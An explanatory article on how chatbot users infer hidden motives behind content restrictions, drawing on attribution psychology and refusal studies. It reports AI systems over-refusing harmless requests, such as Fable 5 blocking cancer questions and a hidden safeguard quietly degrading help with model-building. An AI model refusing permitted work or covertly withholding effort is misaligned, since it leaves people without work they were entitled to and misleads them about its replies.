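# How users infer hidden motives behind AI content restrictions

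## What can a user see when a chatbot refuses?

Companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek place content restrictions on them. A content restriction is any rule or mechanism that stops an AI system from producing something a user asked for. Users run into restrictions during a conversation, usually without being told why the rule exists, and many come up with their own explanation, such as that the company is pushing a political view or fears a lawsuit. An inferred motive is the reason a user believes is behind a restriction, whether or not it is the real one.

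In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, would not answer basic questions about cancer. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) shows a less capable Anthropic model taking over in a screenshot. The user could see the question, the answer and a notice that the model had switched. Anthropic had promised this notice in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The user could not see how close the question had come to being allowed, who had set the limit, or what they feared. The user also could not tell whether Fable would have answered a cancer researcher with a different account.

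An Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had always blocked help with biological weapons, and that for the new model it had chosen to be "overly conservative", to the point of blocking most queries tied to biology. Users could learn this explanation from the news, but not from the chatbot's reply alone.

### Where a restriction can arise

Some restrictions are trained into the model. A developer first trains a language model to predict a huge body of text, then trains it further to behave as the developer wants, which includes declining certain requests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) describes this further training as an effort to fit the model to the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Paid workers help by comparing answers and testing for failures. The developer sets these limits, but the user sees them as ordinary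 replies from the model, often with a reason given. The model generates that reason the same way it generates any other sentence, so it may not match the developer's actual reason, and the user cannot check whether it does.

Training can also make a chatbot more cautious without making it refuse. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models from six companies 17 differently worded questions about each of 400 books, half of which had drawn formal challenges in American schools or libraries. Only 30 of the 40,800 replies were refusals, but warnings appeared 8 to 15 percentage points more often in replies about the challenged books. Yu and colleagues point out that a model learns which titles are controversial from news stories and library records, before the developer trains it to respond to users in a particular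 way. The company may therefore not have intended some of the caution a reader notices.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator of an app or website places before every conversation. The operator may be the model's developer or another business that pays to use the model. Users normally can't see these instructions, but they can see that the same model behaves differently in different products. Anthropic measured the difference by sending Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt, 94.67 percent of the replies gave no help with the harm. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, safety instructions in the system prompt raised the share to 99.53 percent. Someone who used both would find the model stricter on claude.ai, with no explanation on the screen.

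A refusal may come from a filter that is separate from the model. Anthropic calls its filters classifiers, which are other AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. The company that runs the service sets the filters, and the user may get a stock message or an error instead of a reply. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tested how many harmless exam questions Fable 5 would block, warns that the company can retune the filter without changing the model. The same question may therefore be blocked one day and answered a few days later, under the same model name.

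Safety routing sends a sensitive message to a more cautious model than the one the user chose. The company again decides which messages qualify. Fable 5's handover to Claude Opus 4.8 is similar, except that Anthropic chose the substitute because it was less capable and so would be less useful to an attacker. The user sees a label if the company announces the switch, but otherwise may notice only an abrupt change of style. Users have disputed whose interest such switches serve.

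Some refusals depend on the user's account. Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults and offers one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is available to everybody, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits in areas such as biology, is available to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the same arrangement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the versions released in November. To a user with a single account, a refusal under such a rule looks like any other. The user would have to compare two accounts to see that the model can answer and that they lack permission.

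When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it said it would make the model less effective at helping people build advanced language models, and that users would not see this happening. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings, according to the passage quoted in Ready's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). The company expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Ready, a developer who trains recommendation software for a small travel site, saw that the restriction cast doubt on many more answers than that. Ready could not tell whether a poor reply meant that the model was confused, that the problem had no solution, or that a hidden rule had switched on.

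### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a reply in which the system declines all or part of a request, either openly or by steering away from it. Users can easily miss the steering. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, counts replies that redirect the conversation to another topic as refusals. It also ties the definition to what the user expected in that context, so two people could disagree about whether the same reply was a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) cites user studies in which people preferred refusals that included explanations and alternatives over bare denials.

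Partial compliance means giving general information while leaving out the details that could be misused. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user wanted help with a social media campaign. Fable 5.1 helped with the messages but declined to write the posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent voices. It is hard to separate general information from details that could be misused. When asked about injecting an illegal drug, the model would not name a dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading marked many such replies as failures because of the procedural detail they gave. A user reading the same reply could notice only that the dose was missing.

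Some refusals involve no restriction. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds of harmless request that a model should not simply carry out, including those that leave out necessary information, those the system cannot support and questions with no definite answer. A user who is already looking for rules can mistake the system's inability to do something for a rule against it.

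### Why systems refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In a filter, for example, a classifier in effect scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the company chooses the score at which the system steps in. Lowering that threshold stops more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. No threshold can stop every dangerous request and allow every harmless one, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence.

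When few users intend harm, even an accurate filter mostly stops harmless questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that one biology question in 10,000 comes from somebody planning harm, and that a filter catches 99 percent of dangerous questions but wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 questions, it will stop about 101, and about 100 of those will come from people who meant no harm and know that the suspicion was misplaced.

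A company that fears a catastrophe will accept many such interruptions. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely and soon, even if that meant overly broad safeguards, so it would temporarily send most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at the company, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic knew some benign requests would fail at first. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Much of what Fable 5 blocked in June therefore depended on how broad Anthropic had chosen to make its safeguards.

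"False positive" can therefore mean different things to the company and the user. Anthropic uses the term in its September system card for uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Blocking the cancer questions in June was probably not a mistake by that standard, since the company meant the filter to catch most of biology, but the person asking would plainly see it as one.

Published rates need the same care. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 on claude.ai refused 0.34 percent of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, or about one in 300. The company ran that test without the filters it uses in its live service, so the figure covers the model and its system prompt only. With the filters on, Anthropic said of the earlier Fable 5 that they stepped in during fewer than 5 percent of sessions, a count that takes in justified blocks as well as false alarms. Outside testers met them more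 often. *The Batch*-style averages hide the spread between subjects:

 in that AI newsletter's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the switch to the weaker model on roughly 8 percent of a broad mix of tasks, while another firm, Vals AI, met refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. In June a novelist might never have seen a block, and a biology student might have seen little else.

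Training and system prompts involve a similar tradeoff. The safety instructions on claude.ai made Fable 5.1 better at handling harmful requests but also raised its over-refusal rate from zero to 0.34 percent. Anthropic reported that another model, Sonnet 5, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more. The tradeoff can improve, though. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless prompts than Fable 5 (0.34 versus 0.59 percent) and handled harmful ones almost exactly as well.

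### Five explanations for one refusal

A user can explain a refusal in five broad ways. Harm reduction means restricting an output because it could injure the user or someone else. Ideology means the rule serves the political or moral outlook of the people who wrote it. Corporate self-protection means the company wants to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity, regulatory trouble or cost. Government pressure means the restriction results from a state's laws, orders or threats. Error means nobody intended the system to decline the request.

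More than one of these explanations can apply to the same refusal. Dai and colleagues note that Chinese law requires AI companies to ensure that generated content reflects "core socialist values". A refusal there can therefore result from government pressure, express an ideology, and protect the company from punishment.

Anthropic's hidden limit on help with building language models also had mixed grounds. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation, which first raises the safety concern that recent models can speed up their own development, then adds that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks the terms of service. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the limit as a sign of worry about rivals, especially in China. Critics who saw commercial interest and defenders who saw safety both had a point.

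It helps to ask separately why a rule exists, why it is so broad and why it blocked a particular request, since each may have a different reason. Fable 5 had a biology filter because of fears about biological weapons. The filter caught questions about cancer largely because Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, before it had built a narrower filter.

A user's suspicion is warranted if the hidden motive they suspect helped produce the restriction, and unwarranted if it didn't. This doesn't depend on how well the user reasoned, since even a careful person can reach a false conclusion from the little a chat window shows, and a careless one can guess right. "Hidden" means hidden from the person in the conversation, even if the information has been disclosed elsewhere. For example, Anthropic disclosed its invisible safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page document, which few of the people it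 affected are likely to have opened.

By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 withheld cancer information because the company had put an early release ahead of precision, so a user's suspicion of political motives would be unwarranted. In other cases the motive is unclear. Dai and colleagues repeatedly asked several models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics, and in early September 2025 they found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had begun refusing material on medication abortion. At about the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill that let people sue anyone who sends abortion pills by mail. Fear of lawsuits, political pressure, medical caution or a faulty update could all fit the timing. The audit recorded when the refusals began, which is not enough to tell whether a user who blamed the Texas bill was right.

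## How do people get from a refusal to a motive?

A user who blames a refusal on politics or fear of lawsuits is inferring someone else's motives. Psychologists were studying how people make such inferences decades before chatbots existed. Participants in their studies judged essay writers, salespeople, campus censors and television editors, but almost never chatbots, so applying the results to AI refusals is mostly extrapolation.

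### Settling on one cause

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in the early 1970s that people weigh the possible causes of an event against one another. *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle* (Pirok, 1983) quotes his discounting principle, under which a cause's role "is discounted if other causes are also present". For example, a student's praise for a lecture is weaker evidence that the student enjoyed it if the student also needs a reference from the lecturer.

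Suppose a chatbot declines to discuss a politician and says that its answer might mislead voters. A user who has read that the politician threatened to sue the company has a second explanation for the refusal. Kelley's discounting principle predicts that this user will give less weight to the stated one. Discounting can also reduce suspicion. A user who learns that the company's filter malfunctioned that day has less reason to infer a political motive.

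Kelley attributed discounting to uncertainty. In his account, people know from experience that any of several causes can produce the same event, so when more than one is present they can't tell which produced it. Shaklee and Fischhoff tested this explanation in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (1978). They wrote 24 one-sentence descriptions of events and paired each with two facts that could have caused the event. In one, Susan gives $25 to a cancer research fund, and the two facts are that someone close to her recently died of cancer and that she often gives to charity. The 165 participants estimated the probability that a given fact had contributed to the event. Some saw one fact, some saw both, and some saw both and were told that one of them had definitely contributed.

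Seeing a second possible cause changed average estimates by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning that one cause had contributed lowered the estimate for the other in 44 of 48 comparisons, by 0.12 on average. Shaklee and Fischhoff concluded that people look for one sufficient cause and then dismiss the rest, a shortcut they named the principle of minimal causation. A drop of 0.12 falls well short of dismissal, but it was very consistent, and nothing in most of the stories justified it. For example, a bereavement does not make Susan any less charitable, and both could have motivated her.

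In a second experiment, Shaklee and Fischhoff asked 162 people whether the other cause had been present at all. People who were told that Ellen's tennis opponent had an especially good serve tended to think it less likely that Ellen had been weak from flu. Estimates fell in 37 of 48 comparisons.

If these results apply to chatbots, a merely possible commercial motive should do little to change a user's mind, while an established one should lead the user to discount other explanations. This could happen with Anthropic's hidden limit on help with building language models. A user who felt sure the company wanted to hold back competitors might come to doubt that it had any safety concern, even though it could have both motives.

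### Suspecting an ulterior motive

Steven Fein and colleagues studied what happens when the competing cause is a motive that someone may be hiding. People ordinarily show correspondence bias, which means they treat behaviour as a sign of what a person is like even when circumstances forced it. In the first experiment, participants who learned that a man was following instructions still drew conclusions about him from what he did, but those who had reason to suspect he was trying to ingratiate himself resisted doing so. Participants in a second experiment showed the same resistance when the suspected motive was to avoid an unwanted job. A third experiment showed that suspicious participants had not simply become unwilling to judge anyone's character.

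If users judge companies in the same way, a legally required refusal may still look like the company's own opinion, just as the man's instructed behaviour looked like his own. But a user who suspects a hidden motive will stop taking the company's stated reason at face value. Both predictions are extrapolations. Fein's participants also had only one person to judge, whereas someone facing a refusal may not know whether to judge the model, the company or a government.

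Suspicion in Fein's sense is weaker than belief, because a suspicious person keeps more than one motive in mind. A suspicious user might think that the company could be protecting itself, without yet concluding that it is. Shaklee and Fischhoff's results suggest that this suspicion might turn into belief once a single motive seems certain, which makes the alternatives seem less likely.

A suspicious user also needs some idea of what the hidden motive might be. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what advertisers and sellers want, which tactics they use and how to deal with them. Consumers use this persuasion knowledge to judge the seller as well as the product. It resembles the folk theories, or informal explanations of how an opaque system works, that social media users form when their posts disappear.

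Campbell and Kirmani (2000), whose work appears in *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of research notes, found that whether people use what they know depends on how easily a motive comes to mind and how much attention they can spare. Their participants judged a salesperson, some as customers and others as onlookers. When an ulterior motive was easy to think of, both groups took it into account. When it was less obvious, the customers, who were busy with the conversation, thought the salesperson was more sincere than the onlookers did.

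By analogy, someone in the middle of a task might shrug off a refusal that looks sinister to people who later see a screenshot of it. News of a lawsuit against the company would make it easy for both the user and those people to explain the refusal as self-protection. But Campbell and Kirmani studied selling, and a refusal differs from a typical sales pitch because the company is withholding something the user wants. Persuasion knowledge probably matters most when the chatbot gives a reason, because the user can then see that reason as public relations.

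### Resenting the limit itself

People can also resent a restriction without having any view about its purpose. In his theory of psychological reactance, published in 1966, Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel free to do or believe something want to recover that freedom when somebody threatens it, and that they then find the forbidden option more attractive.

Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, tested the theory in a situation fairly close to a chatbot refusal. They recruited 194 students at the University of North Carolina to listen to a recorded speech, then told most of them they would not hear it because a group on campus had objected. One speech argued that police should never be allowed on campuses, which most students disagreed with, and the other argued for mixed dormitories, which most supported. The censor was either the YM-YWCA,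 which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a hard-right organisation they disliked. In half the groups, the experimenter added that the censor had just completed a two-year study of the subject, to make it seem expert.

In seven of the eight combinations, the ban made students keener to hear the speech than a comparison group that knew of no ban. On a 21-point scale where 1 meant "very much", the averages for those seven ran from about 4.8 to 5.9. When the YM-YWCA, presented as expert, blocked the speech opposing campus police, the average was 13.9, and students were less keen than the comparison group. Except in that combination, students' attitudes also generally moved towards the position of the speech, which they had never heard.

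The students' opinion of the censor's reasons did not explain the difference. The exceptional group found the YM-YWCA's reasons for the ban no better than the other YM-YWCA groups did, yet responded in almost the opposite way. Worchel and colleagues inferred that a censor would gain nothing by justifying itself, but their experiment can't support so broad a claim because they did not compare a good justification with a poor one. They did find that the ban made students like the YM-YWCA somewhat less. Its average rating worsened from 3.27 to 4.21 on a scale where 10 meant dislike. The John Birch Society's rating did not worsen, perhaps because students already thought badly of it or expected it to censor things.

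Reactance also occurs when a rule has a straightforward protective purpose. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, studied housewives after a local ordinance banned phosphate detergents to reduce pollution. Women who had lost the product thought more highly of it than women in a comparison group. Women who had to switch brands also had a lower opinion of how well phosphate-free detergent cleaned, relative to the banned kind, than women who could keep their usual brand.

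When a filter built to stop biological weapons blocks a harmless question about cancer, the user might react similarly, wanting the answer more and thinking less of the company. If the blocked question concerned a disputed political claim, the user might even become more inclined to believe the claim. But reactance alone does not supply a motive, so the user still has to infer why the company made the rule, and annoyance may make an unflattering explanation easier to accept.

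*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) found that chatbots can provoke reactance when they give unwanted advice. The study's 158 participants acted out scenarios such as planning a meal of a burger, fries and a coke. They felt angrier, and felt their freedom was more threatened, when a chatbot bluntly told them not to have it than when one politely suggested something healthier. But the participants were playing assigned roles and could have ignored the advice. A refusal leaves a real user without the answer, at least from that chatbot, and the study did not test whether people resent that more.

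### Seeing hostility in the same material

Political loyalty can affect what people notice, as well as how they explain it. In September 1982, militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut, and American television covered the question of Israel's responsibility at length. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 36 minutes of this coverage to 144 Stanford students. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The students then rated the programmes from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

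Pro-Israeli students gave an average of 2.9, neutral students 3.8 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each partisan camp thought that the same footage favoured the other. Each also believed that the personal views of the programmes' editors leaned towards the opposing side.

Vallone and colleagues found that pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students remembered the same programmes differently. Pro-Arab students reported that 42 percent of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16 percent. The two groups also judged the programmes by different standards, because someone who believes that the truth lies almost entirely on one side will regard a balanced account as unfair. The gap in perceived bias remained even after a statistical adjustment for what students thought they had seen.

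Within each camp, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. Vallone and colleagues suggest that better-informed people can think of more facts that they believe a fair programme would have included. Knowledge and emotional involvement were closely correlated among these students, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The effect depends on people caring about the subject. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 percent said the media had been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89 percent said it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, few of whom felt strongly about either candidate, to rate particular newspaper and magazine articles. They found no general tendency to see hostile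 bias.

Vallone and colleagues thought that referees, marriage counsellors and labour arbitrators might face the same accusations as the editors. A chatbot that handles political questions is in a similar position, although their experiment can't show that users respond to it the same way. If they do, when a chatbot declines to compare two candidates, each candidate's supporters could think it is protecting the other from an unflattering comparison. The most committed and best-informed users would be the most likely to think so, while users who don't care about the subject might not suspect a political motive.

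Complaints from both sides would not prove that a chatbot was even-handed. Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the news programmes were fair, and they declined to say which side was closer to the truth. Chatbots are harder to judge because each user sees different conversations, whereas the Stanford students all watched the same tape. Two people who disagree about a chatbot's slant may both be accurately describing what they saw.

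### When suspicion is a reasonable guess

A careful user with no bias or resentment can also come to suspect a political motive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, describes the reasoning. For each explanation, the user multiplies its probability before the refusal by the probability of the refusal if that explanation were true. The user then divides each result by the sum of all the results to get the revised probabilities.

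Suppose a user asks a harmless question about politician A and the chatbot refuses. The user considers four explanations: a rule meant to prevent harm, a faulty filter, an ideology that favours A, and corporate self-protection. The example leaves out government pressure and assumes that only one explanation is true, although real restrictions can have several causes. All the numbers are invented.

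The user begins by giving the harm rule a probability of 40 percent and the other three explanations, a faulty filter, a company worried about trouble and an ideology that favours A, 20 percent each. A sensible harm rule would seldom block a harmless question, so the user puts the chance of this refusal under that explanation at 2 percent. The user puts it at 10 percent for the faulty filter and for the worried company, and at 20 percent for ideology, because a refusal would protect A from scrutiny. Multiplying each explanation's starting probability by its chance of producing the refusal gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for the harm rule, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the filter and the same for the company, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for ideology. The total is 0.088, and ideology's share of it is about 45 percent, up from 20 percent at the start.

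The user then asks the same question about B, A's rival, and the chatbot refuses again. A harm rule or a fear of trouble that caused the first refusal would very probably cause the second, so each gets a 90 percent chance of producing it. A faulty filter might misfire again, so it gets 30 percent. An ideology that favours A would be unlikely to block a question about B, so it gets 10 percent. Multiplying each chance by the user's belief in that explanation after the first refusal, then dividing by the sum of the results, gives the last column.

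| Explanation | Belief at the start | Chance of refusing the question about A | Belief after the first refusal | Chance of then refusing the question about B | Belief after both refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rule | 40% | 2% | 9% | 90% | 20% |
| Faulty filter | 20% | 10% | 23% | 30% | 17% |
| Ideology favouring A | 20% | 20% | 45% | 10% | 11% |
| Self-protection | 20% | 10% | 23% | 90% | 51% |

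After a single refusal, ideology is the most likely of the four explanations, so a user can reasonably suspect it on thin evidence. The suspicion is still more likely to be wrong than right, because the other three explanations together account for 55 percent of the probability. If a faulty filter caused the refusal, the user's suspicion was mistaken even though the reasoning was sound.

The result depends heavily on what the user believed beforehand. A user who gave ideology a 50 percent chance before the first refusal, with the rest divided among the other explanations in the same proportions, would reach 77 percent after it. A user who began at 5 percent would reach 15 percent. The two could see the same refusal, reason equally well and still disagree sharply, even without the differences in memory that Vallone and colleagues found.

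Ignoring the possibility of a filter error makes every deliberate motive look more probable. If the user never considers a faulty filter and divides its 20 percent proportionally among the other explanations, the first refusal raises ideology to 59 percent instead of 45. After both refusals, self-protection is at 62 percent instead of 51. People who stop at the first sufficient cause, as Shaklee and Fischhoff's participants tended to, could easily overlook error, because a motive is a more satisfying explanation than a badly set threshold.

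The second question does more than the first to separate the explanations. If the chatbot had answered it, the probability of ideology would have risen to 68 percent, followed by the faulty filter at 27 percent. Because the chatbot refused, the probability of ideology fell to 11 percent, lower than where it began. A third refusal, about another of A's rivals and with the same chances of refusal under each explanation, would bring it to about 2 percent. Auditors make such comparisons systematically in paired-prompt tests, which can come close to ruling out partisanship. But they can't rule out an ideology that doesn't take sides, because a company that believed on principle that chatbots should keep out of politics would have its chatbot refuse all of these questions.

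The comparison rules out neither self-protection nor the harm rule. After the first refusal, self-protection was two and a half times as probable as the harm rule, and that ratio stays the same however many rivals the user asks about, because the later refusals are equally likely under both explanations. To tell them apart, the user would need to ask a question for which they predict different responses, such as one whose answer could embarrass the company but not hurt anybody.

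## How does the wording of a refusal change how users read it?

In the example of politicians A and B, the user learned only that the chatbot had refused. A real refusal may also include an apology, a reason, a criticism of the question or an offer to discuss something else, and any of these can give the user another clue to the motive. Researchers have compared such wordings in experiments, mostly to find out which ones annoy people least.

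### Giving a reason

*As an AI language model, I cannot*, an early experiment by Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about requests beyond the model's technical abilities and one about requests that its policies ruled out. One style was a brief denial with no reason, and they called the other three factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style.

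Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles and also varied whether the person asking meant harm. They gave each of 20 questions that look harmless on their own a benign and a malicious backstory. For a question about how vaccines work, the participant was either a medical student with an assignment or someone drafting a speech to claim falsely that vaccines are ineffective and harmful.

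Each of the 480 participants, all in the United States, read eight questions with their backstories and replies that GPT-4o had written in advance, which produced 3,840 ratings. Four of the replies answered the question in full. Each of the other four used a different strategy: a direct refusal such as "I can't answer that", a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer related topic, or partial compliance. The partly compliant replies were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing, so their candor is debatable. Some participants saw refusals only when their role was malicious, and the rest only when it was benign.

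Participants rated every reply from 1 to 7 on several measures. The table shows average scores calculated from the study's regression, which estimates how much each strategy raised or lowered a score compared with a full answer.

| Reply | Transparency | Frustration | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.52 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.11 | 5.34 |
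| Refusal with explanation | 4.25 | 4.61 | 2.84 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 3.58 | 4.57 | 2.78 | 4.25 |
| Direct refusal | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.07 | 3.60 |

Explaining a refusal improved perceived transparency far more than it reduced frustration. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered the transparency score by 2.63 points, while an explained refusal lowered it by 1.10, less than half as much. Direct refusals raised frustration by 2.85 points and explained ones by 2.31, so the explanation removed less than a fifth of the increase.

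For the transparency question, participants rated how open the chatbot seemed in its "decision-making about what to disclose", which was the closest the survey came to addressing the reason for a restriction. A high score does not show that a participant believed the reason, because someone could find a chatbot completely open about a rule and still think the rule existed to protect the company. Partial compliance also scored slightly higher on transparency than an explained refusal, although it concealed the restriction, so participants may partly have been rating how much information they received.

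In the earlier experiment, Wester and colleagues found that people generally appreciated a change of subject. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, however, this kind of redirection satisfied people about as little as an explained refusal and seemed less transparent.

Zheng and colleagues also calculated an effect size for each factor, meaning the share of the variation in a rating that the factor accounts for. These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100 percent. How well a reply matched the participant's expectations accounted for 73 percent of the variation in satisfaction, 39 percent in frustration and 35 percent in transparency. Whether the participant's role was benign or malicious accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in helpfulness and almost none in the other ratings.

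The figures for expectations are hard to interpret, because participants rated how well a reply matched their expectations just after reading it, in the same short survey as everything else. Anyone who was pleased with a reply would probably say that it did. The effects of the refusal strategy are better evidence, since the researchers assigned it. Strategy accounted for 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate a reply seemed, while the role the participant played accounted for 0.04 percent. Even people playing someone with bad intentions thought a full answer was more appropriate than a refusal.

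The role mattered more than these averages suggest, because its effects on different types of reply largely cancelled out. The regression implies average satisfaction scores for direct refusals of about 1.7 among people in harmless roles and 2.4 among those in malicious roles. For full answers, people in harmless roles gave the higher scores. Zheng and colleagues conclude from one part of the regression that malicious users react worse to refusals. But that part has no clear meaning by itself, because in their design the role and the type of reply together determine whether the chatbot handled the request correctly. The averages for direct refusals show the opposite, with people in harmless roles less satisfied. Most people stopped by a broad filter, such as the one on Fable 5's biology answers, also have a harmless purpose.

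The participants were playing roles, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in character. A medical student who really needed to know about vaccines might have been angrier, or might have opened another website.

Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models and found that they rarely used partial compliance, even though it seems to be the kind of refusal that bothers people least. They used it even less when the user's purpose was malicious. One possible cause is the reward model, which scores replies during training so that the main model learns to produce replies that score well. The researchers tested five publicly available reward models, plus GPT-4o acting as a judge, and these often scored partial compliance lowest of all the kinds of refusal. A curt refusal might therefore get its tone from a reward model, and a user who takes that tone as a sign of the company's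 attitude could be inferring an intention that nobody had. But the study did not show which reward models companies use for their own products.

### When explanations stop helping

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether giving a reason still helps as the number of refusals increases. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with a mix of true and false answers. Most participants also saw either two or four refusals, and half of this group got a short explanation that the system had found too little information or conflicting information.

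Giving a reason raised satisfaction with each refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two refusals. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reasons had no clear effect on how people rated the system as a whole.

These refusals concerned uncertainty, and Nahar and colleagues excluded polarising subjects such as politics and religion, so the result may not apply to content restrictions. If it does, giving a reason would help least where a filter is broadest, as Fable 5's was for biology.

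The same participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a reply informed users. The wording of a refusal could please them and still mislead them about why the restriction exists.

### Where a reason puts the blame

In these experiments, the researchers chose what kinds of reason to give. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons models give on their own. They sent 200 harmful prompts, covering 14 kinds of harm, to 16 models. They then used another model, GPT-5.5, to sort the 3,200 replies with a scheme they had developed. Its labels for the type of reason matched human judgements in 72 of 77 test cases.

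The models declined 77 percent of the time. Of these refusals, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited a policy and 1 percent claimed the model could not do the task. In another 2 percent of all cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned an error. Li and colleagues left those cases out of the count but described them as in some ways the barest refusals.

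The classification draws on older research into how people justify turning down a request. An ethical reason, such as that an act would be harmful or illegal, places the fault in the request and so in the user who made it. The model also appears to endorse the moral judgement. A policy reason places the responsibility on whoever wrote the rules, usually the company, and presents the model as merely bound by them. A claim of inability places the responsibility on the model. If the chatbot gives no reason, the user cannot tell from the wording whether the obstacle is the request, the company or a malfunction.

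These differences suggest predictions about the motives users infer, though Li and colleagues did not test them. A user who asked a harmless question knows that an ethical objection does not fit, and may conclude that the filter made a mistake or that the company holds moral views the user does not share. A policy reason draws attention to the company, which could make the user more likely to think that the company is protecting itself. A bare refusal gives the user little new evidence, so they would have to rely mostly on what they already believed about the company.

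The reason for a refusal that sounds most self-serving can also be the most accurate. When Fable 5 blocked questions about cancer, "Our current policy blocks most biology questions" would have described the restriction correctly. An ethical reason would have wrongly suggested that asking was improper.

Models differ greatly in the reasons they give for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92 percent of its refusals. GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, and two older models from Meta also refused mostly without a reason. A user who switches chatbots might therefore think the second company is more moralistic, even if both companies forbid the same things.

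OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4 percent. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbot refusals opened with an apology but went on to lecture users about what was "important" and "not appropriate". Evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that newer models have mostly dropped the apology but kept the moral judgement.

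A kindly worded refusal can still imply an accusation. When a user asked how to injure somebody with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended seeing a mental health professional. Li and colleagues argue that such advice can imply that the user is disturbed, which may feel as judgmental as open criticism. Refusals had the most caring tone when prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, but about 40 percent of those refusals still presented the request as wrong.

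All the prompts in this study were harmful, so the shares may differ for refusals of harmless questions. The researchers also examined only what the models wrote, not whether users felt blamed or whom they blamed in return.

### What users said about refusals

Tang and colleagues asked people who used chatbots for mental health support what refusals had meant to them. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had encountered a refusal while seeking support, so the study can show what kinds of interpretation exist but not how common they are.

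The researchers distinguish hard refusals, which state plainly that the system can't help, from soft refusals, which change the topic. Some users took hard refusals as a message from the company. One called a hard refusal "corporate" and "clearly different from the main system". The change of voice suggested to this user that someone other than the usual conversation partner was replying. The user may have been right if a filter or a second model produced the text, but the change of voice doesn't show why the company added it.

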